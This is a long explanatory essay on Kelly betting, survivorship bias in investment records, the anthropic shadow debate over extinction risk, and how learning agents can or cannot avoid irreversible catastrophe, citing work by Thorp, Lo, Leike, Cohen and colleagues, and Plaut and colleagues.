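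Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, defends the strategy but accepts that Samuelson's points are theoretically correct. The best reply in the paper comes from the economist Harry Markowitz, who considers it reasonable to say that the Kelly investor does better in the long run because, with probability one, there is a time after which that investor stays ahead for good. He adds that the Kelly rule is asymptotically optimal if a person's utility depends on the growth rate instead of final wealth, a criterion Samuelson had already called arbitrary. Peters, in *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, makes the same complaint about utility functions, because people are free to choose one that justifies reckless bets.

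Samuelson's argument is logically stronger. Markowitz's reply works for someone who already cares about growth, but it doesn't show why a person who would rather avoid a 2.7% chance of losing 87% of their money should care about growth. It does give a reason not to stake more than the Kelly fraction, because a larger stake brings bigger swings and slower long-run growth.

### Why practitioners stake less

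A Kelly bettor can still suffer large losses along the way. Thorp shows that the chance of ever falling to a fraction x of the starting amount is approximately x. So there is about a 50% chance of losing half the money at some point, and a 10% chance of losing nine tenths of it. Staking half the Kelly fraction reduces the chance to about x³, which is 12.5% for losing half and 0.1% for losing nine tenths.

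The cost in growth is much smaller. For small stakes, ln(1 + f) is close to f − f²/2, so with an edge of e = p − q the growth rate is approximately

g(f) ≈ ef − f²/2

This curve is a parabola that peaks at the Kelly fraction, f = e, and returns to zero at twice that fraction. A bettor who stakes c times the Kelly fraction gets c(2 − c) times the maximum growth, so staking half the Kelly fraction keeps 75% of the growth and halves its variability.

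Ziemba reports a simulation that shows both the attraction and the danger of Kelly betting. In each of 1,000 runs, an investor starts with $1,000 and makes 700 bets at odds from 1-1 to 5-1, each with an expected profit of 14% of the stake.

| | Full Kelly | Half Kelly |
|---|---|---|
| Median final wealth | $17,269 | $8,043 |
| Lowest final wealth | $18 | $145 |
| Runs that ended above $1,000 | 870 | 954 |
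| Runs that ended above $100,000 | 166 | 1 |

The worst full Kelly run lost over 98% of the money on 700 favourable bets, without borrowing and with the odds known exactly.

Outside a simulation, bettors have to estimate their edge, as do AI agents that bet on football matches. Suppose the 60% coin really wins 55% of the time. A bettor who stakes 20%, the Kelly fraction for a 60% coin, is staking twice the correct amount and gets essentially no growth. A bettor who stakes half that, 10%, has the right stake for the true coin. Underestimating the edge does less harm. If the coin wins 65% of the time, the 10% stake gives up about 45% of the possible growth, but wealth still grows by 2.5% a bet.

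Uncertainty about the edge is not in itself a reason for a log maximiser to bet less. At any fixed stake, the growth rate is linear in the probability of winning, so a coin that is equally likely to be a 55% or a 65% one has the same average growth rate as a 60% coin, and the best stake is still 20%. The reasons to stake less are a dislike of large losses and a tendency to overestimate the edge. Thorp expects overestimates because a system found by searching past data may owe some of its apparent success to luck, and one that works attracts competitors who reduce its profits. He recommends staking between half and all of the estimated Kelly fraction.

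Thorp also tested this approach with real money, betting on sports for 101 days in 1994 from a bankroll of $50,000, with deliberately low estimates of the edge. The profit was $123,000, partly due to luck. Ziemba lists famous investors who seem to bet like Kelly investors, including Warren Buffett and George Soros, but says the evidence about those two is circumstantial. Their success is weak support for the approach in any case, because a list of famous investors leaves out those who bet the same way and lost.

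### A score of minus infinity

The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a bet with any chance of leaving someone with nothing has an expected log wealth of minus infinity, however large the possible gain. Someone who maximises expected log wealth would therefore refuse to stake everything, even if the chance of losing were one in a trillion.

This is defensible for a gambler who intends to keep compounding forever. Wealth of zero stays at zero, and no finite amount of earlier growth makes up for losing all future growth. The score also rarely matters to someone who stakes a fixed fraction below 100%, because they never lose everything if money can be divided without limit. Thorp therefore redefines ruin as wealth that falls below any given amount, however small, and stays there. A minimum bet of a cent makes literal ruin possible again, though it is very unlikely if the minimum is small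 compared with the starting amount.

The Kelly criterion is much harder to defend as a general measure of how bad ruin is. It treats a one-in-a-trillion chance of ruin as just as bad as certain ruin, so it cannot rank two policies that both carry some risk of ruin. The long-run average criterion has the same weakness. People accept small risks of death every day for modest benefits, and few would want advice that ruled out all such risks.

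People who empty one account also usually have money elsewhere. Consider a person with $1,000 in the bank and $25 in a game with the 60% coin. On a single toss, they would maximise the logarithm of their total wealth by staking all $25, because the Kelly stake is 20% of $1,025, or $205, which is more than they have in the game. If the game offers hundreds more tosses, they should stake less, because going broke would also end their chance to keep playing, a loss that may be large but is finite.

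Giving ruin a finite score changes the best strategy. Samuelson concluded that betting a fixed fraction of wealth is not optimal for utility functions that are finite at zero wealth and have an upper limit. The best strategy usually takes more risk than Kelly when wealth is low and less when it is high. A designer who trains a program on log wealth also has to give ruin a finite score, because the program cannot learn from a reward of minus infinity. If the designer sets a floor at one ten-thousandth of the starting wealth, for example, losing everything from the start lowers the reward by about 9.2, the same amount that multiplying the starting wealth by 10,000 would add.

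### An experiment with a biased coin

Haghani and Dewey (2016), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, gave 61 people $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin, enough time for about 300 flips. The instructions stated in bold that the coin had a 60% chance of heads. Participants could bet any amount in their account on either side and would receive their final balance by cheque, up to $250. They learned about this cap only when they placed a bet that could reach it. Most were students of economics or finance, or young professionals at finance firms.

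By the end, 28% of players had gone bust, which Haghani and Dewey define as having less than $2 left. Only 21% had reached the maximum, counting anyone with at least $200. The average payout was $91. In simulations, a player who always staked between 10% and 20% of their money on heads reached the maximum 95% of the time.

The average stake was 15% of the account, close to ideal, but bets swung widely between small and very large. Eighteen people staked everything on a single flip, some of them on tails. Several said they had doubled their bets to try to recover losses. Two thirds bet on tails at least once, and those who did so most often were more likely to do it after a run of heads. Only five people had heard of the Kelly criterion, and it didn't seem to help two of them.

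Several features of the experiment limit how far its results generalise. The participants were few and mostly male, and Haghani and Dewey did not compare them with a group that had received advice. They thought people would do better on a second attempt but did not test this. A quarter of those who answered a question about the coin's bias did not believe it favoured heads. Kelly is also not the exact solution to this game, because payouts were capped and because $25 was a small part of what the participants owned, which could justify larger bets at first.

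None of this justifies staking everything. A player who used a steady stake could expect to leave with nearly $240. Staking the initial $25 on one flip carried a 60% chance of winning another $25 and a 40% chance of losing that opportunity. Participants also had to stay in the room for the full half hour, even if they went bust.

Meder and colleagues' participants made choices closer to Kelly's advice when gambles compounded, but the experimenters had fixed the size of each gamble. Haghani and Dewey's participants had to choose their own stakes, and in interviews afterwards they found the idea of always staking a constant fraction surprisingly unintuitive.

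## Survivors, league tables and records that hide risk

Drawing conclusions from a list of successful investors, such as Ziemba's, is an example of survivorship bias, which is judging a group by the members that have not dropped out. The evaluator wants a policy's average return but calculates its average return given that it survived, which is higher whenever poor results make a policy more likely to drop out.

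### A league table of 100 policies

Suppose an evaluator runs 100 policies for 100 steps and ranks them by return. Fifty are safe and earn 1 point per step. The other 50 earn 2 points per step but have a 1% chance of failing at each step. Each safe policy finishes with 100 points. A risky policy passes that total on its 51st step. About 60% of the risky policies get that far, so about 30 of them rank above every safe one. About 12 of those 30 have failed by the end of the test.

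An evaluator who deletes the failed policies sees about 18 risky ones, all with 200 points. The average for all 50 is 127, so deleting the failures raises the average by 73 points and hides that nearly two thirds of the group failed.

Keeping the failed policies in the table corrects the average, but the ranking still misleads because a policy keeps its points when it fails. One that failed at step 90 has 180 points and ranks far above a safe policy that can go on earning indefinitely. Two in five of the top 30 policies would earn nothing if run for another 100 steps, so a buyer who picks one of the 30 at random can expect about 77 points from those steps, compared with 100 from any safe policy.

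| Steps in the test | Return of each safe policy | Average risky return, all 50 | Average risky return, survivors only | Risky policies above every safe one | Of those, already failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 127 | 200 | 30 | 12 |
| 300 | 300 | 190 | 600 | 11 | 9 |
| 500 | 500 | 199 | 1,000 (usually no survivors) | 4 | nearly all |

Lengthening the test corrects the group averages before it corrects the top of the table. At 300 steps, the risky policies earn much less than the safe ones on average but still hold the top 11 places. Someone who copies the winner will therefore choose a risky policy, even though comparing the two averages would have led to the correct choice.

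### How large the bias is in fund returns

Many commercial databases of investment funds list only funds that still operate. *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies* (Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues, 1992) showed that leaving out closed funds can make past returns appear to predict future ones.

For example, suppose no manager has any skill. Steady funds earn 5% every year, volatile funds either gain 25% or lose 15% with equal probability, and any fund that loses more than 10% in a year closes. After two years, the only volatile funds still open are the quarter that gained 25% twice. In a database of survivors, every fund that came top in the first year also came top in the second, although volatile and steady funds have the same expected return of 5% a year. Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues found that this survivorship effect could be strong enough to explain the evidence that past performance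 predicts future performance. Brown, Goetzmann and Ross (1995), in *Survival*, add that looking only at surviving securities creates a spurious relationship between return and risk.

In *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues (2002) measured survivorship bias in 2,071 US share funds from 1962 to 1995, 725 of which had disappeared by the end. The funds that disappeared had earned about 4% a year less than the survivors. Leaving them out raised the average return by 0.07% a year in one-year samples, but by about 1% a year in samples longer than 15 years.

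Survivorship bias grows with the length of the sample because funds seem to close after several poor years taken together. A return from the sample's last year has affected only one decision about whether to close the fund, while an older return has affected several. If each decision depended on a single year's return, the bias would be the same for samples of any length.

In these data, leaving out the failed funds weakened the evidence that good performance persists, the opposite of its effect in the simple example. When closure depends on performance over several years, a fund that starts badly stays open only if it recovers, so a sample of survivors contains too many recoveries. The direction of the bias therefore depends on what makes funds disappear.

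A bias of one percent a year is small compared with the distortion in the league table, mainly because a mutual fund that disappears has rarely lost everything. In an average year, 2.2% of the funds merged with another fund and 1.0% liquidated. The true bias may be somewhat higher, since Carhart and colleagues could find no returns for 53 of the funds that disappeared. Researchers have calculated biases of roughly 2% to 3% a year for hedge funds, which are private funds with few restrictions on how they invest.

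An investor can't use these averages to work out how much to deduct from one fund's record. Deducting 1% from every surviving fund's record makes sense only if all funds have the same expected return, and in that case an investor has no reason to choose a fund by its record. *Picking Through the Alpha Graveyard* (2018) notes that earlier research mostly measured the bias across whole groups of funds or avoided it by using complete databases, and argues that investors need a correction they can apply as they make decisions.

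### Why top performers are often risk-takers

Jerker Denrell, who studies how organisations learn, applied the same reasoning to business advice in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003). He argued that a risky practice with no effect on performance across all firms can appear to improve it among the firms that survive, because risky firms tend to do either very well or very badly, and those that do very badly disappear.

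A Stanford article about this research (Krakovsky, 2004) describes the seminar that gave Denrell the idea. The speaker said serial entrepreneurs were unusually persistent and could win support for projects that most people doubted. Denrell thought people would also need these qualities to fail spectacularly, because a bad project costs most when its founder won't give up and keeps persuading others to pay for it.

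Ranking can produce an impressive winner even when nobody drops out and everyone takes the same risk. In *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, Lo (2001) considers managers with no skill, each with a true Sharpe ratio of zero. The Sharpe ratio is the return above that of a riskless investment, divided by the standard deviation of returns. Over one year, the best of five such managers has an average ratio of 1.16, and the best of 30 averages 2.04. The winner is no more likely than anyone else to come first the following year.

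Trusting the firms that have lasted longest can be a mistake. In *When More Selection Is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) simulated 50 firms whose performance was the sum of luck and skill, with skill worth 1 for half the firms and 0 for the rest. In every period, new firms replaced the worst 10%. When a firm's luck was permanent and came from a heavy-tailed distribution, the share of skilled firms among the survivors first rose and then fell back towards one half. Firms that had lasted 100 periods were less likely to be skilled than those that had lasted 20.

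Firms that survive 100 periods must have extremely high performance, but when luck is heavy-tailed, such performance is poor evidence of skill. Under the distribution Denrell and colleagues used, a new firm with a performance of 1.6 is about 2.6 times as likely to be skilled as unskilled. At a performance of 20, the ratio is only 1.1, because skill adds just one point and nearly all the rest must come from luck.

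Long survival was a good sign when luck followed a normal distribution or changed in every period. Denrell also argues that when early success makes later success easier, the highest performers do not have the highest expected skill. Neither argument requires the top firms to have taken more risk than others, so risk-taking is only one reason a high rank can mislead.

### A fund that sold insurance against a crash

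Lo's best-known example is a hypothetical hedge fund, Capital Decimation Partners, that sold put options on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. A put option pays its buyer if a price falls below a set level, called the strike price, by a certain date. Investors buy puts as insurance against a fall in the market. The seller keeps the buyer's payment, called the premium, but has to cover any loss below the strike price.

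The economist James Hamilton gives an example on the blog Econbrowser. With the index at about 1,250, a put with a strike of 1,150 cost about $750 and paid $100 for every point the index fell below the strike. If the index stayed above 1,150, the seller kept the $750 premium. If it fell by a fifth, to 1,000, the seller owed $15,000, or 20 times the premium.

Each month, Lo's fund sold puts that expired within three months and had strikes about 7% below the index. Lo calculated how the fund would have performed at actual market prices from January 1992 to December 1999.

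| | Put-selling fund | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of $1 after eight years | $27.20 | $3.67 |
| Worst year | +22.1% | −1.6% |
| Losing months out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |

This is a gain of about 51% a year. (Hamilton gives 41%, which is the same growth expressed as a continuously compounded rate.)

Lo's list of the fund's positions gives enough detail to calculate what would have ruined the fund. In December 1991, with the index at 387, the fund had $10 million and sold 2,300 puts with a strike of 360. Each point below 360 at expiry would have cost the fund $230,000, so a fall of about 19% in the index would have used up all its capital and the premiums. The index had fallen by about 20% in a single day in October 1987, just over four years before the record starts.

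As the fund grew, it used its profits to sell more puts instead of keeping them as a reserve, so a crash of roughly the same size could have ruined it in any year.

Something similar happened to the hedge fund manager Victor Niederhoffer, whose funds also held large positions in S&P 500 puts. The market fell sharply on October 27, 1997, and the funds could no longer meet their brokers' minimum capital requirements. *Option Strategies* (Santa-Clara and Saretto, 2004) reprints Niederhoffer's letter telling investors that their money appeared to be gone: "We took risks. We were successful for a long time." Niederhoffer believed the funds could have avoided liquidation if they had delayed it by one more day.

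Lo's record shows a gain of 4.6% for the month that included this crash. Lo valued the fund only on monthly option expiry dates, and the index had recovered by the next one. A fund's monthly record can therefore show no sign that it came close to failing between valuation dates.

Selling puts was not necessarily a bad bet. Santa-Clara and Saretto studied option prices from 1985 to 2002, a period that includes the 1987 crash. For each dollar of short-dated puts they sold with strikes 10% below the market, sellers kept an average of 59 cents a month, but their worst loss was about $20. An investor would have avoided these strategies only if crashes had been two or three times as frequent.

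However, brokers demand more collateral as losses grow, and sellers who can't provide it have to close their positions at a loss. When Santa-Clara and Saretto accounted for this, the Sharpe ratio of one of the best strategies became negative. Even when selling puts is profitable on average, a record without a crash makes it look much safer than it is.

### What five clean years are worth

A clean record can be weak evidence of skill. Suppose a fund manager with no skill sells insurance against a disaster that has a 1% chance of happening each month. Premiums equal expected payouts, and the manager sells as much insurance as the fund's capital can cover. The fund gains about 1% in every month without a disaster and loses everything when one happens, so its expected profit is zero.

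The chance of 60 months without a disaster is 0.99^60, or 55%. More than half of such managers will therefore go five years without a losing month, and their funds will grow by 83%. The other 45% lose everything, so the average return across all managers is zero.

Suppose an investor thinks that one manager in ten is skilled and certain to have a clean record, while the other nine are selling this insurance. Five clean years are then only 1/0.55, or about 1.8, times as likely from a skilled manager as from an unskilled one, so they raise the probability that the manager is skilled from 10% to just 17%. Ten clean years raise it to 27%. A clean record must last about 25 years before it is 20 times as likely from a skilled manager as from an unskilled one.

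This comparison is generous to the skilled manager, because real skill rarely prevents every loss. A manager who makes money in 95% of months has less than a 5% chance of 60 winning months in a row. An unbroken run of gains would then be about 12 times as likely to come from the seller of insurance as from the skilled manager, so it should make the investor more suspicious.

Looking at more managers may not help, because one crash can ruin them all. If 50 managers sell insurance against unrelated disasters, there is practically no chance that all of them go five years without a disaster. If they all sell insurance against the same disaster, the chance is 55%, the same as for a single manager.

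Funds can share a danger that ordinary statistics fail to reveal. Lo gives an example of two funds whose returns are unrelated except during a shock that has a 0.1% chance of occurring in each period. The correlation between their returns is about 0.91 during a shock but about 0.01 across all periods. An investor who checked past returns would therefore conclude that holding both funds spread the risk.

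### Information beyond returns

The most useful information is how much the fund would lose in a specified disaster. Investors often rely instead on Value at Risk, an estimate of the loss that a fund should exceed only, say, 5% of the time. Lo contrasts a Value at Risk of $10 million for the coming week with a conditional estimate for the same fund of $100 million if the S&P 500 falls by 5% or more and $1 million otherwise. Investors can see from the conditional estimate when to expect large losses and how large they could be.

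Past data can rarely show how probable the disaster is. Lo calculates that an investor would need 475 years of observations to estimate a yearly risk of 5% from its frequency alone, with a standard error of one percentage point. Investors can still ask what the fund would owe after a market fall like the one in 1987, because that depends on its contracts and not on how often such falls happen.

Smaller market falls can provide a warning. In August and September 1998, Lo's fund lost about 32% in total, while the index fell by about 14%. Those losses were a better clue to its risk than its annual returns, including its 87% gain for 1998. Comparing a fund's behaviour in rising and falling markets makes such warnings easier to spot. An index Lo examined of hedge funds that invest in emerging-market shares rose by only 0.16% for each 1% rise in the S&P 500, but fell by 1.49% for each 1% fall.

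A list of a fund's holdings may not reveal its risk. Lo describes a second hypothetical fund that sells no options. It buys more of a share when the price falls and sells some when it rises, adjusting the amounts and its borrowing so that its gains and losses match those of someone who has sold put options. An investor who received weekly lists of its positions in 500 securities would see ordinary share trading and could easily miss the danger.

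Lo points out that catastrophe reinsurers take the same kind of risk as the fund, but openly. They study the possible losses and hold capital to cover them, so their customers and investors know why the income is steady in most years. The league table would give equivalent information if it listed each policy's hazard and whether the policy is still running.

### Survival as evidence about extinction

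Although an outside observer can in principle find the funds that closed and the robots that never returned, humans cannot find their own extinction in the historical record, because nobody would be left to look. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that this makes people underestimate the risk of natural catastrophes such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions.

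They start with a single period in which a catastrophe happens with probability P and humanity survives it with probability Q. By Bayes's rule, the probability that survivors find a catastrophe in their past is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is one half and Q is one tenth, the estimate from the record is 1/11, so the true probability is 5.5 times as large. As Q approaches zero, this ratio grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in historical estimates when the event would certainly cause extinction. They recommend correcting for the effect and using evidence that doesn't depend on human survival, such as the number of asteroids whose orbits pass near Earth.

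Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the calculation but rejects the conclusion. Survivors do tend to find fewer catastrophes in their past than the true rate would suggest, but having survived for so long is itself evidence that the rate is low. If there have been k eruptions in n periods and humanity survived them all, the probability of that history is proportional to

P^k × (1 − P)^(n − k) × Q^k

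The last factor doesn't contain P, so it doesn't affect which value of P fits best. The best estimate is k/n, the frequency in the record, as it would be for a coin. Ćirković and colleagues' own formula for a series of disasters has the same form, which supports Thomas's objection.

Suppose the record contains one eruption in 11 periods and humanity has a one in ten chance of surviving each eruption. If the probability of an eruption in each period were 1/2, humanity would have had a 0.14% chance of surviving all 11 periods. If it were 1/11, the chance would have been 39%. Survival is therefore about 280 times as likely at the lower probability. Among surviving histories, however, one with exactly one eruption is about four times as likely at the higher probability, which is the effect Ćirković and colleagues describe. Together, survival and the single eruption favour the lower probability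 by about 72 to 1, the same ratio as for a coin that landed heads once in 11 tosses.

Whether survival counts as evidence depends on how the observer selected the survivor. Thomas gives the example of a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet. None of them has had a fatal heart attack, but that is no evidence for the diet, because the researcher would have found some centenarians even if the diet were unhealthy. If the researcher had instead chosen ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, the diet would look very good. Similarly, an investor learns much more from a fund's survival by following it from its first day than by finding it in a database search for funds with long records.

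Defenders of the anthropic shadow can reply that humanity is more like the centenarians, since only a species that survived could ask the question. Thomas answers by imagining a Martian whose existence doesn't depend on what happens on Earth. The Martian could have found that life on Earth had ended but finds that life survived, so it estimates the eruption rate from the record in the usual way. A human with the same geological evidence differs only in knowing "I am the human" instead of "I am the Martian", and Thomas sees no reason for that to change the estimate.

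This reply depends on Thomas's assumption that people should still match their expectations to the known chances, as they would with a coin, when a catastrophe affects how many people will ever exist. Some theories of how people should reason about their own place in the world imply otherwise. Thomas's position is more convincing because it requires fewer unusual assumptions, but it doesn't settle the wider dispute.

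Thomas applies the argument to an estimate of natural extinction risk by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019). Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, which is about a million times more likely if the yearly risk of extinction is 1 in 100 million than if it is 1 in 14,000. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues worried that this comparison would be misleading if a species needs a long time to develop before it can study its own past. Thomas replies that the need for such a period would be an empirical discovery, and that having survived it would still be evidence of a low risk. The estimate assumes a constant rate of extinction from natural causes, so it does not cover nuclear war or other recent human-made dangers.

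## What a learning agent can discover about a ruin it has not met

Two hundred thousand years of human survival is good evidence that natural extinction is rare. A delivery robot that has crossed the crowd safely 30 times has much weaker evidence, because 74% of robots would get that far even if each trip carried a 1% chance of ruin. The robot also has to choose a route for its next trip. Most learning algorithms avoid this difficulty by training in environments where ruin isn't permanent.

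### Learning with resets

A reset returns the agent to a starting state when an episode ends. In a simulator, a programmer can send robots through the crowd 10,000 times and lose about 100 of them, which is enough to estimate the chance of loss per trip to within about 0.2 percentage points. After each loss, the learner misses only the rest of that episode. If the episodes are long enough and the code records each loss as a termination, the algorithm can learn to go around the crowd.

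Suppose a deployed robot scores each route by the average reward it has received there, and usually takes the route with the higher score. As long as the robot is working, the direct route through the crowd scores 90 and the safe route scores 80, whether it has made ten trips or five hundred. The first trip that could lower the direct route's score would also permanently stop the robot, so all its experience before then favours the route through the crowd.

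An agent that allows for dangers it hasn't seen does better, but its evidence is still one-sided. Suppose the robot starts out thinking that the crowd is equally likely to be harmless or to carry a 1% hazard. Each clean trip multiplies the odds of danger by 0.99, so the probability of danger falls to 27% after 100 clean trips and to 5% after 300. This reasoning is correct, but a working robot only ever gets good news from the crowd, and going round gives it no news at all. (The agents that bet on Peters's coin at least saw their losses and played again in the next episode.)

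Training in a simulator first helps an agent avoid a danger only if the simulator includes that danger. For example, a programmer who never thought of vandals will simulate a crowd that slows a robot down but never damages it. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) argue in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that sufficiently general agents will inevitably meet situations in the real world that their training did not include.

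### Regret and recoverable mistakes

Researchers often judge a learning algorithm by its regret. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) defines regret as the expected total reward of the best policy for the environment minus that of the agent over the same number of steps. Any agent that has to learn will have some regret. The usual goal is for regret to grow more slowly than the number of steps, so that the average regret per step approaches zero. If total regret grows with the square root of the number of steps, a run 100 times as long has ten times the regret.

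One well-known guarantee covers Markov decision processes, environments in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it limits regret after t steps to

d × S × √(At)

where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and d is the diameter, the average number of steps it takes to get from one state to any other. No policy can get a destroyed robot back to work, so the diameter of the robot's world is infinite and the guarantee is empty.

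A better algorithm can't solve this in general. Leike gives an example with two environments. In the first, one action leads to a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the other leads to a reward of 0 forever. In the second, the actions are swapped. The agent has to choose before it has seen anything, and its later choices have no effect. Over m steps, whichever action it picks has a regret of m in one of the two environments. Tossing a coin gives an expected regret of m/2 in both.

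Sublinear regret therefore needs a further assumption. Leike's version, recoverability, compares two agents. One acts as badly as possible up to some time and then switches to the best policy, while the other follows the best policy throughout. The difference in the value of their positions must shrink to zero as the switch gets later. Plaut and colleagues point out that other research makes similar assumptions. The standard model of online learning assumes that the agent's actions have no permanent effect, while work on reinforcement learning typically assumes either that every action is reversible or that the agent gets regular resets.

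### How a trapped agent can count as optimal

Asymptotic optimality is a less demanding standard. It requires the value of the agent's policy to approach the best value possible from its current position, in every environment in a given class, so the agent doesn't have to make up for past mistakes.

This leaves a serious flaw, because a robot destroyed on its first trip reaches optimality sooner than one that is still working and learning. Once the robot is destroyed, even the best possible policy would earn nothing, so the gap between the robot's reward and the best possible reward is zero.

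Requiring asymptotic optimality can also drive agents into traps, because a trap might contain a large reward that an agent would miss if it never looked. Leike concludes that, when some mistakes are permanent, an agent either gets caught in a trap or is not asymptotically optimal. This formulation is credited to the philosopher Toby Ord.

### Destroyed or incapacitated

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) states this dilemma as a theorem. The theorem covers any agent that is certain to become asymptotically optimal in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. It assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that there are no resets, and that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning no sequence of actions leads to nearly maximal reward forever.

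Under these conditions, any event you can name will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, after some point, the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to bring it about with even a small fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent will either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its power to act. An autopilot that can't crash the plane, for instance, can't be steering it. (They accept that the word doesn't suit a program that only plays chess.)

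The proof shows that such an agent must try everything again and again. Suppose the robot stops crossing the crowd after 40 crossings, and that a second city is identical to the first except that a 41st crossing brings maximal reward forever. The robot has had the same experience in both cities, so it stops crossing in both. But a computer could simulate the second city, so the agent's guarantee has to cover it. The best policy there is to cross once more, and the robot falls short of it by a fixed margin every time it reaches the crowd. The robot therefore isn't asymptotically optimal, which contradicts the starting assumption.

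The same argument applies after 41 crossings, with the treasure moved to the 42nd, and so on. If every crossing carries at least some fixed risk of destruction, the robot is certain to be destroyed eventually. The "no heaven" assumption matters because a robot that had already received nearly the maximum reward would have nothing to gain from another crossing.

A weaker standard requires only that the agent's average shortfall approach zero. An agent that meets it still either gets destroyed or stops having regular opportunities to be destroyed. Cohen and colleagues examined three leading agents that meet one standard or the other. One of them, Thompson sampling, repeatedly picks a model of the world at random, weighted by probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. All three agents try everything, whether or not the environment contains a heaven.

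The theorem does not specify when the destruction will happen. Suppose a robot takes the direct route with probability 1/t on trip t. It will cross infinitely often and is certain to be ruined, but after a million trips it has crossed only about 14 times and has an 87% chance of still working. That chance falls to one half only after about 10^30 trips. This schedule shows how long certain ruin can take, although it would not make the robot optimal in every computable environment.

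A more basic objection is that nobody should want an agent to take the second city seriously. The class of all computable environments includes every world in which some pointless act is rewarded only on its 41st repetition, and an agent that could rule out such worlds would not have to keep testing them. Cohen and colleagues largely agree. One of them wondered as a child whether he would fly if he jumped from high enough, and never tested it, even though he could have been missing out on a great deal. Cohen and colleagues treat the theorem as a reason for researchers to choose a different goal. The theorem is a much weaker basis for predicting how practical systems will behave, because their designers have not promised that they will be optimal in every conceivable world.

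### The Bayesian agent that stops exploring

A Bayesian agent gives each possible environment a prior probability, updates these probabilities as it learns, and maximises its expected discounted reward. The theorem may not apply to such an agent, because it may decide that further exploration isn't worthwhile.

Cohen and colleagues give an example with a discount factor of 0.9. One action always pays 0.5. The other pays nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but the prior probability that it never pays is one half. At the start, there is a 25% chance that the second action already pays. On a scale where 1 means maximal reward forever, trying it once is worth about 0.59 on average, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never pay rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46, so the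 agent stops trying and will never find out, even if the action begins to pay at step 200.

Whether a Bayesian agent is cautious in the right places depends on its prior. Suppose the robot discounts by 0.99 per trip and considers only two possibilities, a harmless crowd and one with a 1% hazard. Always going direct is worth 9,000 points if the crowd is harmless and about 4,480 if it is dangerous. The safe route is worth 8,000 in either case. The robot should therefore go direct if it puts the probability of danger below about 22%.

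A robot that starts with a 25% estimate that the crowd is dangerous never enters it, so its estimate never changes. One that starts at 20% goes straight through and becomes more confident that the crowd is safe with every trip it survives. The first robot gives up 10 points a trip forever if the crowd is harmless, and the second is eventually destroyed if it is dangerous. Both robots reason equally well, but neither can find out which of them had the better prior in time to act on it.

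The robot's choice depends on its discount factor as well as its prior. With a discount factor of 0.9 per trip, it would go direct even if it were certain of the danger.

Leike shows that for any computable policy, there is a "dogmatic" prior that makes a Bayesian agent follow that policy as long as the policy's expected value stays above a chosen small amount. The prior gives most of its weight to worlds in which any departure from the policy leads to zero reward forever. An agent that follows the policy never sees evidence against those worlds. In one of Leike's examples, an agent that should predict a sequence of bits gets only a third of them right, fewer than it would by guessing, because it expects disaster if it tries anything else. Caution that comes from a prior can therefore protect an agent from a real trap or keep it in a bad habit, and the agent may not be able to tell which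 from its own experience.

### Survival as a product of chances

Plaut and colleagues change both the agent's objective and its source of information. In each round, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round.

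Adding up the delivery robot's payoffs would hide the danger, because the total over 100 direct trips would be 99 out of a possible 100, although only 37% of robots complete all the trips. The agent never observes its payoffs, because in real life people see whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

Regret here is the mentor's chance of surviving all the rounds minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want total regret to approach zero as the planned number of rounds grows, so a low average per round isn't enough. They also want the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to approach zero, so that it becomes self-sufficient.

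In general, no algorithm can reliably avoid catastrophe if it rarely asks its mentor questions. As the share of rounds in which the agent asks questions approaches zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1, which means that in the worst case the mentor is certain to survive and the agent is almost certain not to. This holds even if the agent knows all the inputs in advance.

The proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections. Suppose there are a million rounds, with inputs spread evenly over 10,000 sections, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and the other carries a risk of catastrophe that rises from zero at the edges to 1 in 20,000 in the middle. A separate coin toss for each section decides which action is safe, so an answer about one section doesn't help in another. The agent never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections, so it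 can only guess there, and it makes about 450,000 mistakes. Each mistake carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but together they leave the agent a 1 in 77,000 chance of surviving.

### What a mentor makes possible

The agent can succeed if the mentor follows a rule from a known class that is simple enough to learn. For example, suppose the mentor sends the robot through the square only when fewer than a certain number of people are there. The agent then has to learn only that number, whereas for the sections in the impossibility proof it would have to learn 10,000 unrelated answers.

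Plaut and colleagues also assume "local generalization", which means that if the mentor's action was safe in one situation, taking it in a similar situation is nearly as safe as doing what the mentor would do there. The added risk is at most a constant, L, times the distance between the two situations.

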